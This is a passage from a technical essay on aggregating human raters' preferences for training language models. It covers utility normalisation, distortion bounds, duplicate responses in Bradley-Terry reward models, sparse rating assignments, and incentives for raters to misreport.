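Aziz proves that any outcome with at least a fraction α of the maximum unit-sum welfare is α-Pareto optimal, however anyone rescales their utilities. The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose x has at least a fraction α of the maximum welfare but is not α-Pareto optimal. Then some y satisfies the inequalities above. Adding them up over everyone gives α × W(y) > W(x). But W(x) is at least α times the maximum welfare, which is at least α × W(y), so this is a contradiction.
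2. Now multiply person i's utilities by any positive number cᵢ. Both sides of that person's inequality grow by the same factor, so it holds after the change exactly when it held before. No y can therefore satisfy all the inequalities in the new units.

A rule with a distortion of 4 under unit-sum selects outcomes that are 1/4-Pareto optimal in each rater's true units, even though nobody knows those units. This avoids both complaints. A developer can use normalised utilities in the proof and then discard them.

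This guarantee is very weak, however. An outcome satisfies it if just one rater gets more than a fraction α of the most that rater could get, because that rater's inequality then fails for every y. A response that one rater loves and 999 hate therefore satisfies it. Both responses in the warfarin example do too, since the patient prefers one and the remaining raters prefer the other. The converse implication fails because, in the election with 100 voters, a is fully Pareto optimal but has only 1% of the best possible welfare.

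For plurality, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than one that follows from a simple argument without normalisation. Plurality has a distortion of up to m², so with ten responses the theorem implies only that the winner is 1/100-Pareto optimal. But the winner is some rater's favourite, so no other response can give that rater more utility. If that rater's utility for the winner is positive, the winner is α-Pareto optimal for every α below 1.

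The theorem also gives no particular reason to choose unit-sum, because the first part of its proof works for any sum of people's utilities with positive weights. An outcome with a fraction α of the maximum raw score, or of the maximum unit-range total, is therefore α-Pareto optimal too. A developer who cares only about this property can choose whichever weights make the mathematics easiest.

Finally, "any rescaling" covers multiplication but not adding a constant. Suppose X and Y are the only two responses, and every rater values X at 60 and Y at 100. X is then 0.6-Pareto optimal at best. Subtracting 50 from every utility gives 10 and 50, which makes X only 0.2-Pareto optimal. Such a shift doesn't change which responses are Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense, but the approximate version needs a meaningful zero, which a rater's liking for a response doesn't have.

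### Ten thousand candidate responses

A prompt has far more possible answers than an election has candidates. Suppose a developer considers 10,000 of them, so that √m is 100. With the constants included, the best randomised rule has a distortion between 50 and 200, and the bound for plurality is 100 million. If there are 1,000 raters and the best response has a welfare of 500, a distortion of 200 guarantees an expected welfare of at least 2.5. That is better than the 0.1 expected from picking a response at random, but the chosen response could still be terrible. The corresponding Pareto guarantee, with α at 1/200, excludes only lotteries that some alternative would improve on at least 200-fold for every rater.

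The rule that achieves this bound would also work badly in a chatbot, because it would draw half its answers uniformly at random from the 10,000 candidates. Ebadian and colleagues note that the share of uniform draws can be as small as 0.0001 without changing the order of growth, though the constant gets worse. The theory doesn't count the harm from those draws, because the lowest possible utility is zero, so a dangerous answer can't score lower than a useless one. The theory also assumes that every rater has ranked all 10,000 responses.

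Voting with probabilities is no better. With 10,000 responses, the bound of 1/(1 − ε) applies only once there are about 2.35 million raters. Caragiannis and Procaccia also prove that the distortion stays below a constant once there are about m ln m raters, here roughly 92,000, but the formula in their proof gives a bound of about 217 at that point.

Ge and colleagues write that bounds depending on the number of responses, m, have "little bite" for RLHF. In their model, where each person puts weights on d features of a response, the best randomised rule has a distortion of order √d, whatever the value of m. Their proof gives an upper bound of 2√d, which is 10 for 25 features. The bound would be 128 if the features were the 4,096 coordinates of a language model's internal representation, so the improvement depends on describing people's tastes with few features.

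Linear utilities also require non-negative features and weights, but a language model's representation usually has some negative coordinates. Each person's weights must be a mixture of the feature vectors of the available responses, and the rule needs those vectors as input. Without them, the best bound Ge and colleagues prove is of order d. For deterministic rules, they prove an upper bound of order d³ and a lower bound of order d². They also show that distortion can become unbounded again if the features and weights are not normalised.

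Worst cases may be rare in real data. Ge and colleagues calculated distortion for samples of film ratings and for a survey of opinions on abortion. Distortion fell as they used more features, although its theoretical lower bound rises with the number of features. A developer can also calculate the best guarantee for the rankings they have collected. In an example from Ebadian and colleagues, two of three raters rank A first and the other ranks B first and A second. Picking A about 59% of the time and B the rest has a distortion of 1.54 on these rankings, well below the 1.83 that no rule can beat across all rankings of three options.

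*Computational Aspects of Distortion* makes this calculation much faster. For 1,000 voters and 60 options, its program finished in under 150 seconds on simulated rankings, while the earlier method mostly failed to finish within three hours. The number of variables grows in proportion to n × m, so 1,000 raters and 10,000 responses would still require tens of millions.

Predictions of raters' utilities can improve the bounds further. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues study rules that receive rankings along with predicted unit-sum utilities, which may be wrong. A deterministic rule can achieve a bound of order m when the predictions are correct, but its bound is then of order m³ when they are wrong. Intermediate trade-offs are possible, but no deterministic rule can have a bound below m − 1 when the predictions are correct and still have a finite bound when they are wrong. Predicting only which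 option is best doesn't help.

Predictions become far more useful if the developer tosses a coin between the option with the highest predicted welfare and the best rule based on rankings alone. Expected welfare is then at least half the maximum if the predictions are right, however many responses there are, and at least half of what the rankings alone guarantee if they are wrong. The first guarantee is the only one here that stays strong for language models, but it requires accurate predictions of unit-sum welfare. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons doesn't supply them, because its single score for each response doesn't show what share of each rater's total utility that response represents.

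## How the result depends on which responses are rated

A rater's total utility depends on which responses are included. An election has a ballot and an estate has an inventory, but a prompt comes with no list of possible responses. Halpern and colleagues describe these responses as effectively unbounded, with human feedback covering only a sparse part of them. If more and more responses that a rater values at 10 were added, the total would grow without limit and the share of any one response would shrink towards zero. Developers who divide by the sum therefore have to sum over the responses they happened to sample. The winner can then depend on which other responses were sampled and which raters saw them.

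### Duplicates

Suppose again that raters 1 and 2 each give 80 points to A and 20 to C, while rater 3 gives 0 to A and 100 to C. The language model then produces A′, a paraphrase of A that all three raters value as much as A.

| Method | A | A′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum, without A′ | 1.60 | – | 1.40 |
| Unit-sum, with A′ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| Unit-range, without A′ | 2 | – | 1 |
| Unit-range, with A′ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

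Under unit-sum normalisation, adding the paraphrase A′ makes C win, although nobody has changed their mind about A or C. Raters 1 and 2 now have totals of 180 instead of 100, so each of their points counts for less. Rater 3 gives A′ zero points, so their total stays the same.

In general, adding k copies of a response divides a rater's weight by 1 + k × v, where v is that response's share of the rater's original total. Raters 1 and 2 gave A 80% of their totals, so one copy divides their weight by 1.8. Copying a response therefore puts it at a disadvantage, because the raters who like it most lose the most weight. If the model had produced a paraphrase of C instead, A would have won by 1.33 to 0.83. Anyone who can add responses to the sample could make A lose by paraphrasing it.

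Voting theorists call such copies clones, and since Nicolaus Tideman's work in 1987 they have studied which voting rules are unaffected by them. Clones are rare in elections but common in language model outputs. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers, each of which can be worded in many ways. A developer can merge exact copies before normalising, which restores A's win here. Merging paraphrases is harder, because somebody has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

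Duplicate responses do not affect unit-range normalisation, because a copy is never better than a rater's best response or worse than their worst. Duplicates can change z-scores, since they affect both the mean and the standard deviation, though A still wins this example under z-scores.

### Extreme responses

Unit-range normalisation has its own weakness, which Arrow objected to. Adding a response that no rater favours can change which of the others wins. Suppose raters 1 and 2 value A at 60 and C at 40, while rater 3 still values A at 0 and C at 100. A wins under unit-range by 2 to 1. The model then produces D, a dangerous answer that all three raters value at 0. The scales of raters 1 and 2 now run from 0 to 60 instead of 40 to 60, so C rises from 0 to 2/3 for each of them, and C wins by 2.33 to 2.

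Unit-sum selects C with or without D, by 1.8 to 1.2, because a response worth nothing adds nothing to anybody's total.

D might count as useful context in Peitler and Schlag's sense, but whether it appears in the sample depends on chance. If the model produces such an answer 5% of the time, a sample of four further responses includes at least one about 19% of the time. The choice between A and C would then vary from one sample to the next.

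### When there is more to share

Dividing by the sum causes a similar problem when people share goods. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2015) studies how to divide something like land or time among people who value its parts differently. A rule is resource-monotonic if nobody ends up worse off when it divides a larger amount. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai test each welfare rule with people's values as given, and again after dividing each person's values by their total. Maximising the sum is resource-monotonic only with the values as given.

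To see how this happens, suppose three heirs value the parts of an estate as follows, and then discover that it includes another field.

| Heir | Orchard | House | Barn | Mill | New field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 150 |

Without the field, everybody's total is 100. Ben gets the orchard, because it is 50% of his total and only 40% of Ann's. With the field, Ben's total is 200 and Cat's is 250. Cat gets the field, which is 60% of her total and 50% of Ben's. But the orchard is now only 25% of Ben's total, so it goes to Ann. Ben's inheritance has fallen from 100 to 50 because he wanted a field that he didn't get. Without normalisation, Cat would get the field and Ben would keep the orchard.

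Aziz mentions this problem in a footnote to his list of reasons for normalising. Unit-range normalisation doesn't avoid it, because each heir's worst outcome is getting nothing and their best is getting everything, so the two normalisations give the same figures. Maximising the minimum share of the total also has the problem. Maximising the product of values avoids it, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's unit.

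The comparison with responses is imperfect, because a model gives one response at a time, and under any reasonable rule a new response that wins may leave some raters worse off. But in the example with the paraphrase, adding a response that doesn't win moves raters 1 and 2 from a response they value at 80 to one they value at 20. If raw utilities are summed instead, adding a losing response can't change the winner, because the sums for the old responses stay the same.

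### Duplicates in Bradley-Terry training

Training on comparisons doesn't involve unit-sum normalisation, but its results also depend on which responses are sampled. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust to duplicate responses. The fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the data, so a copy of a response counts as another opponent.

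In one example, 40% of raters rank three responses in the order a, b, c, another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. The raters choose with some noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the chance that the response in each row beats the one in each column, with 0.50 for a response against itself.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
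|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Response a has the highest reward until someone adds a copy of c to the rated responses. Because b beats c more often than a does, the copy helps b more than it helps a, and b then has the highest reward.

If each rater's lowest reward counts as zero, unit-sum normalisation would keep a ahead of b in this example, with or without the copy. The paraphrase that made A lose under unit-sum also wouldn't change the Bradley-Terry ranking, because two of the three raters prefer A to C however many copies of A there are. Under unit-sum, a copy reduces the weight of the raters who favour it, whereas under Bradley-Terry it helps the responses that usually beat it.

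Procaccia and colleagues also trained reward models on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward with the original data, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

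### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in a space S, for instance by using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The weight w(y) of a response y is the fraction of S that lies nearer to y than to any other response in the data. They then choose the rewards r that minimise

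−Σ w(y) w(y′) P(y preferred to y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the first sum covers all pairs of responses, P is the observed win rate, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. With equal weights, this gives the standard fit.

Suppose S is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) takes over most of the area that was closest to (1, 1). The original's weight falls to 0.025 and the duplicate's is 0.395, which makes 0.42 together, while the other two weights stay roughly the same. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if raters value nearby responses similarly, and the observed win rates match the true ones, the change in the learned rewards can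 be made as small as desired by placing the duplicate close enough to the original. In the Paris test, the average rewards for the three topics stayed about the same.

Halpern and colleagues note that this guarantee depends on the choice of embedding, distance and space, so the developer still has to decide when two responses count as close. This matters most when a small change in wording reverses the meaning. An answer that says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin may lie very near one that says it isn't. If so, raters don't value nearby responses similarly, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

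A developer could use the same weights to fix unit-sum, dividing each rater's utilities by their weighted average Σ w(y) u(y) instead of their total. In the first example, suppose A and C each have a weight of 1/2, and A shares its weight with its paraphrase once the paraphrase is added. Every rater's weighted average is then 50 both before and after the addition, so A wins both times. Unlike a sum, the average also stays finite however many responses there are. But each rater's average still has to cover the same responses, and in practice raters see different ones.

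### Raters who see different responses

Suppose all raters agree that responses A, B, C and D merit 90, 60, 30 and 10 points. One rater scores only A and B, and another scores only C and D. Unit-sum normalisation gives A 90/150 = 0.6 and B 0.4, but gives C 30/40 = 0.75 and D 0.25. C wins, although both raters would put A 60 points above it. Adding more raters for each pair doesn't help if the developer averages the scores for each response. Unit-range normalisation also fails to rank A above C, because it gives both a score of 1.

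The mistake comes from how the responses were assigned to raters. If every pair of responses went to equally many raters, the averages would be 0.75 for A, 0.64 for B, 0.44 for C and 0.16 for D, which is the right order. When raters agree and each scores a random set of the same size, unit-sum normalisation always ranks the responses correctly, because a better response gets a larger share of a rater's total than a worse one would in its place.

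Assignment is often not random, though. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scientific reviewers, some of whom prefer to review strong papers while others choose papers that are easy to reject. In reward modelling, if each round of data collection uses different raters, early raters may see mostly responses like C and D, and later raters may see responses like A and B because the model has improved.

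The two raters in this example have no response in common, so their scores don't show how their scales compare. Unit-sum can also fail when raters share some responses. Suppose rater 1 scores A, B and C at 90, 60 and 30, while raters 2 and 3 score only B and C, also at 60 and 30. After dividing by the sum, A gets 0.5 from rater 1. B gets 0.33 from rater 1 and 0.67 from each of the others, an average of 0.56. B beats A, even though all three raters agree and use the same scale, because raters 2 and 3 split their total of 1 between two responses instead of three. Replacing each rater with a thousand like them would give the same result.

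### Why separate normalisation can't work

Allouah and colleagues prove that this kind of failure extends far beyond unit-sum. They ask for a property called sparse unanimity. Suppose that all raters share the same true scores, and that the following conditions hold:

- Each rater reports the true scores for the responses they saw, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Both numbers may differ between raters.
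- Any two raters have at least two responses in common to which each of them gives different scores.
- Enough raters score each response, where "enough" may depend on the true scores but not on who scored what.

A method has sparse unanimity if it recovers the true scores, up to one common multiplier and constant, when raters agree and report their scores honestly and without noise. This seems a modest demand, given those conditions.

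By the theorem, a method fails this test if it normalises each rater's scores separately and then pools the normalised scores one response at a time, provided both steps meet certain conditions. The normalisation must give the same result when a rater's scores are rescaled or shifted by a constant, treat all responses alike, and change smoothly as a middle score moves between the lowest and highest. The pooling must treat all raters alike and all responses alike, and respond smoothly to its inputs. Its output must never exceed a fixed multiple of the largest input, and must approach a value if many inputs converge on it. Unit-range normalisation and z-scores meet the normalisation conditions, and the mean and median meet the pooling conditions.

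The theorem does not cover plain unit-sum normalisation, because adding a constant to a rater's utilities changes the normalised values. The example with B and C nevertheless shows that plain unit-sum lacks sparse unanimity. The version that sets each rater's worst response to zero before dividing meets the theorem's conditions.

The proof uses a long list of responses in which response number a has a true score of a:

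1. For each response from number 3 upwards, a group of raters scores only that response and responses 1 and 2. Any two raters therefore have responses 1 and 2 in common, and the groups can be as large as necessary.
2. A rater in the group for response a reports scores equivalent to 1, 2 and a. Subtracting 1 and dividing by a − 1 turns these into 0, 1/(a − 1) and 1, which the normalisation must treat in the same way.
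3. When a is large, the middle number is close to 0, so the normalised scores are close to those for 0, 0 and 1. These no longer depend on a.
4. All responses with large numbers therefore get nearly the same pooled score, whether their true score is 500 or 1,000.

Under unit-range normalisation, every response from the third onward gets exactly 1. With 1,000 responses, the correlation between the pooled and true scores is about 0.08, and it approaches zero as the number of responses grows.

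The proof uses a deliberately difficult assignment of responses, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the errors are in ordinary data. It does show that collecting more ratings isn't enough by itself to fix the problem. The raters supplied the information needed, because each showed how far response a lies above response 2 relative to the distance between responses 1 and 2, but a method has to compare raters with each other to use it.

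### Scaling raters against one another

Allouah and colleagues' own algorithm, Mehestan, does this in four steps:

1. It applies unit-range normalisation to each rater.
2. It looks for pairs of responses that two raters both scored and on which each rater gave different scores. For each such pair, it divides the second rater's gap by the first rater's gap, ignoring which response each preferred. The average of these ratios is the second rater's "vote" on how much to stretch the first rater's scale. Each rater's multiplier is roughly the average of these votes, including a vote of 1 from the rater themselves.
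3. After applying the multipliers, it compares the scores that raters gave to the same responses, and shifts each rater up or down by roughly the average difference.
4. It pools the adjusted scores for each response, using a variant of the median.

In the example where B wrongly beat A, unit-range gives rater 1's responses A, B and C scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and gives raters 2 and 3 scores of 1 for B and 0 for C. The gap between B and C is 0.5 for rater 1 and 1 for the others, so raters 2 and 3 each vote to multiply rater 1's scores by 2. Rater 1's own vote is 1, so the average is 5/3. For rater 2, the votes are 0.5, 1 and 1, which average 5/6, and rater 3 gets the same. After stretching, all three raters have B at 5/6 and C at 0, and rater 1 has A at 5/3. This correctly restores the even spacing of the three responses. No shift is needed here, but it would be if raters 2 and 3 had scored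 A and B instead, because their zero would then be at B.

If raters can influence each other's scales, a hostile rater could try to shrink the scale of somebody they disagree with. Mehestan therefore lets each rater move a response's final score by at most L, an amount the developer chooses. The averages in steps 2 and 3 exclude extreme values until many raters have voted, and the median in step 4 is pulled towards zero when few people have scored a response.

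This protection makes the guarantee expensive. Mehestan has sparse unanimity if the number of raters who score each response is at least

(8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²,

where the gaps are between the true scores of different responses. For the scores of 90, 60, 30 and 10, the largest gap is 80 and the smallest is 20. With L at 0.1, the formula requires 1,280 raters for each response. Fewer may be enough in practice, but many preference datasets have only one or two.

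Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 raters and 300 responses. Half of the raters never saw the best fifth of the responses, and the other half never saw the worst fifth. When raters scored enough responses, Mehestan recovered the true scores well, while taking the median of unit-range scores did not, even with more ratings. When raters scored very few responses, the median did better, because too few raters could be compared for Mehestan to work well. Mehestan can compare two raters only if they have scored at least two of the same responses. Two raters who each score a random 10% of 300 responses have about three in common, but if each scores a random 50 out of 10,000, they have 0.25 in common on average.

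The simulated honest raters all agreed, so the tests are weak evidence about how Mehestan handles people with different values. When raters disagree, Mehestan still assumes that gaps between shared responses should be about equally large for everyone. In the ibuprofen example, the patient and a lukewarm rater each have a gap of 1 after the first step, so neither votes to stretch the other's scale. Two lukewarm raters can then outvote the patient, as they can under unit-range.

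### A reference set that everyone rates

A developer could instead ask all raters to score the same small reference set of responses, along with whatever else they rate, and divide each rater's scores by their total for that set. Suppose the set contains two responses, R and S, that everyone agrees merit 80 and 20 points. A, B, C and D then get 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, even if one rater sees only A and B and the other sees only C and D. This also corrects for a rater who halves every score, but not for one who adds 20 points to each. A scale that puts S at 0 and R at 1 corrects for both.

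Paraphrases of A and dangerous answers that turn up later can no longer affect anyone's weight, because they aren't in the reference set. Drawing the set from many prompts would also let raters care more about some prompts than others, which rescaling within each prompt prevents.

However, a mistake in scoring a reference response would affect all of that rater's rescaled scores. If a rater scores R at 70 instead of 80, the gap between R and S falls from 60 to 50, and all of that rater's other gaps become 20% larger after rescaling. Using more references, and choosing ones that are far apart in quality, would reduce this problem. Allouah and colleagues warn that the results of methods based on reference responses can also change abruptly when the set changes, which makes it hard to limit any one rater's influence. That is a reason to fix the set in advance rather than let an algorithm select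 it from the data.

Choosing the references is harder when raters have different values, because the choice determines how much each person counts. Suppose the references differ only in tone, and the patient on warfarin and the lukewarm raters all give them utilities of 4 and 6. Rescaling each rater's utilities so that these two responses score 0 and 1 makes the gap between the answer with the drug warning and the one without it 45 for the patient and 1 for each lukewarm rater. It then takes 46 lukewarm raters to outvote the patient, the same as on the common scale assumed in the example. If the references are the two ibuprofen answers themselves, two lukewarm raters are enough.

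A reference set works best when its responses matter about equally to everyone. Judging whether people care equally about tone, for example, requires an interpersonal comparison, but a developer who publishes the reference responses at least makes that comparison explicit, so raters and others can dispute it.

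## Whether a fixed total stops raters from gaming the result

Raters who want a particular response to win may not score honestly. Aziz's fifth reason for normalising is that a fixed total removes one way to cheat. Suppose an executor gives each item in an estate to whoever reports the highest value for it. An heir can then get everything by reporting enormous values for every item. If the executor first divides each heir's values by their sum, multiplying them all by a thousand has no effect. Aziz claims only that normalising blocks some "trivial" manipulations in which people scale all their utilities up or down.

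Raters have less room to do this than heirs do. Only one response can win, so giving top marks to every response achieves nothing, and a slider from 0 to 100 already limits the gaps between scores. In the three-rater example, raters 1 and 2 each scored A, B and C at 100, 80 and 20, and rater 3 scored them at 0, 0 and 10. If rater 3 could give C 1,000, C would win on raw scores by 1,040 to 200. With the slider, rater 3 can give C at most 100, and A still wins by 200 to 140.

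### What a fixed total leaves open

With honest scores, unit-sum selects C by 1.2 to 1.0. Raters 1 and 2 can prevent this by claiming to like only A. Each then gives A a full unit, so A beats C by 2 to 1.

Rater 1 could also do it alone, without changing their scores for A or C. Lowering B from 80 to 0 reduces rater 1's total from 200 to 120, and A then wins by 1.33 to 1.27. If the developer added up raw scores, a lie about B couldn't affect the comparison between A and C. Unit-sum creates this incentive because scoring B honestly reduces rater 1's influence over A and C.

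That lie does little harm, since A also has the highest raw total. The ibuprofen example is more worrying. With honest scores, six lukewarm raters or 82 contented ones are needed to outvote the patient under unit-sum. If the raters all claim to like only the friendlier response, two of either kind are enough. The patient can't respond by exaggerating, because the patient's whole unit is already on the warning.

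*Preference intensity representation* shows how far such exaggeration goes in large elections. One rule it covers is cumulative voting, in which each voter distributes a fixed number of points, much as under unit-sum. In a large election, each extra point for an option changes its chance of winning by about the same small amount. A voter therefore does best by putting every point on the option where a point is worth most, which may be the better of two front-runners rather than their favourite, so cumulative voting has the same equilibria as plurality. If voters score each option separately within a fixed range, they do best by giving each the top or bottom score, which amounts to approval voting. Dhillon and Mertens had expected relative utilitarianism to lead to the same behaviour.

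Approval voting is often better than a fixed total. Suppose 60 raters like both A and B, with half slightly preferring each, and 40 raters like only C. If the 60 can approve both, A and B get 60 points each and C gets 40. If each rater has one unit to give, A and B get about 30 points each, whether the 60 split their units or put them on their favourites, and C wins. The 60 can avoid this only if enough of them agree to back the same response.

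These equivalences can fail in small electorates, where a voter sometimes does best by giving moderate scores. This could matter for prompts with only one or two raters, although a reward model learns from all prompts together.

### A game between groups that share a model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, test the fixed total directly. In their game, a provider fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The rewards must be non-negative and, in one version of the game, sum to 1 over all possible responses. In the other version, the highest reward is 1. The provider then chooses the model θ that maximises

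Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(θ) − D(θ),

where wᵢ is the reported size of group i, vᵢ(θ) is the average reward that the group's reward model gives to θ's responses, and D(θ) is a penalty for moving away from the initial model, such as the KL penalty.

Sun and colleagues prove that a group always has a profitable lie if it values some responses more than others, gives none of them zero, and pays nothing. This holds whatever the other groups report, provided that the trained model still gives every response some chance. With a fixed total, the proof runs as follows:

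1. The group moves a little reward from its least favourite response to its favourite, so the total stays at 1.
2. Training now makes the favourite more likely and the least favourite less likely.
3. The chances of all the other responses move in the same direction. If they fall, the favourite has gained at the expense of everything else. If they rise, everything else has gained at the expense of the least favourite. The group is better off either way.

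The gain can be large. Suppose each of the three raters is a group of one, the initial model gives A, B and C equally often, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1. If all three report honestly, the trained model gives A about 12% of the time and C 87%. If rater 1 moves 0.1 of their unit from C to A, A and C each appear about 49% of the time, and rater 1's expected utility rises from 30 to 60 points.

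Rater 3 has nothing to gain from lying, because they already put their whole unit on C. A second theorem covers groups that give at least one response zero and value some others between zero and their favourite. With a KL penalty, such a group gains by moving reward to its favourite from any response it values above zero but below the trained model's average output.

Both theorems have counterparts for rewards with a maximum of 1. If a group's rewards already run from 0 to 1, the group gains by overstating its rewards for responses better than the model's average output and understating its rewards for worse ones. This again resembles approval voting. Aziz's fifth reason therefore supports a fixed scale, but it doesn't favour unit-sum over unit-range.

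### Paying for honest reports

Sun and colleagues restore honesty by charging each group for the harm its report does to the others. Group i pays

(the most the other groups could get without i) − (what they get with i),

where both amounts include the penalty D. This adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment from auction theory. A group's own benefit minus its payment equals everyone's welfare minus an amount that the group can't influence. The group therefore wants the provider to maximise true total welfare, and an honest report lets the provider do that.

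In a simple case with no penalty, the response with the highest total wins. If rater 1 puts everything on A while the others are honest, A beats C by 1.5 to 1.1. Without rater 1, the other two would get C, worth 1.1 to them, instead of A, worth 0.5. Rater 1 therefore pays the difference of 0.6 for a change that rater 1 values at only 0.4. With honest scores, rater 1 would have paid nothing. But payments preserve whichever result honest scores produce, and here that is C, the response that two of the three raters like least.

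The payments also assume that one unit of normalised utility is worth the same amount of money to everybody. If rater 1 would pay ten times as much as the model assumes, they gain 4 by lying and pay 0.6. A provider who knew what each group was willing to pay could add up those amounts and wouldn't need a fixed total, though richer groups would then count for more.

Calculating the payments exactly requires training an additional model for each group, with that group's data left out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare models saved during the main training run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stop the additional runs early, which can make some payments negative. At least with a KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

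Errors in the reward models also weaken the guarantee. If the provider's version of a group's rewards is wrong by at most ε for any response, each member can gain at most 2ε by lying. When rewards run up to 1, a small ε keeps that gain relatively small. But if a fixed total of 1 is spread over 10,000 responses, the average reward is 0.0001, and even an error of that size could let a member gain more than the average reward.

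### How much lying gained in experiments

Sun and colleagues simulated 100,000 games with five groups and ten responses. One group moved some reward from its least favourite response to its favourite, and the others were honest.

| Reward moved | Average gain without payments | Average change with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | −0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0087 | −0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.0182 | −0.0056 |

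As the theory predicts, lying was beneficial when there were no payments and left the group worse off when there were. The last row is less relevant to a fixed total of non-negative rewards, because the least favourite of ten responses was typically worth only about 0.02 in these games, and subtracting 0.1 would usually make its reward negative.

The researchers also used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. In one game, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In another, the groups cared about the faithfulness and the overall quality of summaries. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how much its rewards differed from the other group's. Either lie could benefit the group when there were no payments, but neither did better than honesty when there were.

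Another simulation had groups of three, one and four members who valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. When the first group exaggerated by a factor of three, its benefit rose from 0.79 to 3.00, the most it could get, while total welfare fell from 5.37 to 3.00. With payments, the group would have ended at −1.58 instead of 0.79.

These larger effects are weaker evidence about fixed totals because the researchers rescaled the true rewards to run from 0 to 1 instead of giving them a fixed sum, and exaggerating by a factor of three can turn a reward of 1 into a report of 3. A provider who rescaled the reports again would undo some of that exaggeration. The researchers also chose the lies, so the experiments show that lying would benefit a rater but not how often raters would lie.

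### Resisting exaggeration without payments

Limiting each rater's numbers can fail to prevent gaming in other models too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater by the weights they put on a response's features, and limits how large those weights can be. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about accuracy. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on accuracy. A wins on total utility, 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like brevity, B wins 0.75 to 0.5. In the worst case, one rater who misreports can remove nearly all the welfare that the best policy would achieve.

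They also prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method (one where nobody can ever gain by misreporting) can end up with only 1/k of the best possible welfare, or a tenth for ten raters. Their own method is approximately strategyproof. It uses the median of the raters' estimated weights on each feature, so someone whose weight on brevity is already above the median can't raise the median by reporting a larger one. The incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. However, the method assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently, which seems unlikely for features such as brevity and completeness.

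In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prevent people from exaggerating the strength of their preferences by counting only which of two responses each person prefers. They prove that this method is strategyproof when utilities depend linearly on known features. Ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons is also strategyproof if raters choose without noise and the trained model faces the same two-way choices as the raters did.

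A chatbot chooses among far more than two responses, so raters again have a reason to lie. Suppose five raters compare every pair of A, B and C. Three honestly rank them B, A, C, and two rank them A, B, C. B wins eight comparisons and A wins seven, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. If the two who prefer A claim that C is better than B, B's wins fall to six, and A comes first with seven.

Counting sides also discards the strength of preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the welfare loss under random dictatorship, one rule of this type, has no upper limit. The worst case arises when a few people care a great deal and most lean slightly the other way, as with the patient and the lukewarm raters. The loss was limited in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses and trolley problems.

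Random checks might preserve more of this information. Núñez and Pivato, in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, propose occasionally ignoring the total and letting one randomly chosen person's ballot decide. With rankings, for example, the rule picks one voter and two options at random and selects whichever option that voter ranked higher. A voter who lied can get a worse option when this happens, and lying seldom helps otherwise, because one ballot rarely changes the result of a large election. The checks can become rarer as the electorate grows, and the method also works for rules that use utilities. However, it assumes that near-ties are very unlikely, which is a poor assumption for a prompt with two raters.

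### Who would bother to lie

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers. Hired raters usually have little reason to work this out. They are paid for the task, may never use the finished model, and don't know how others scored the same responses. They have more reason to work quickly or to guess what the person checking their work wants to see, and a fixed total prevents neither.

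Users who give feedback have a greater stake in the result. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives the example of navigation apps such as Waze, which collect feedback from people who use their recommendations. It criticises existing methods for assuming that these users report honestly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on annotators' incentives typically assumes contracted professionals. Its method shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives less weight to users whose choices suggest poor judgement. That should catch careless users, but someone who judges most answers well could still lie about a political question.

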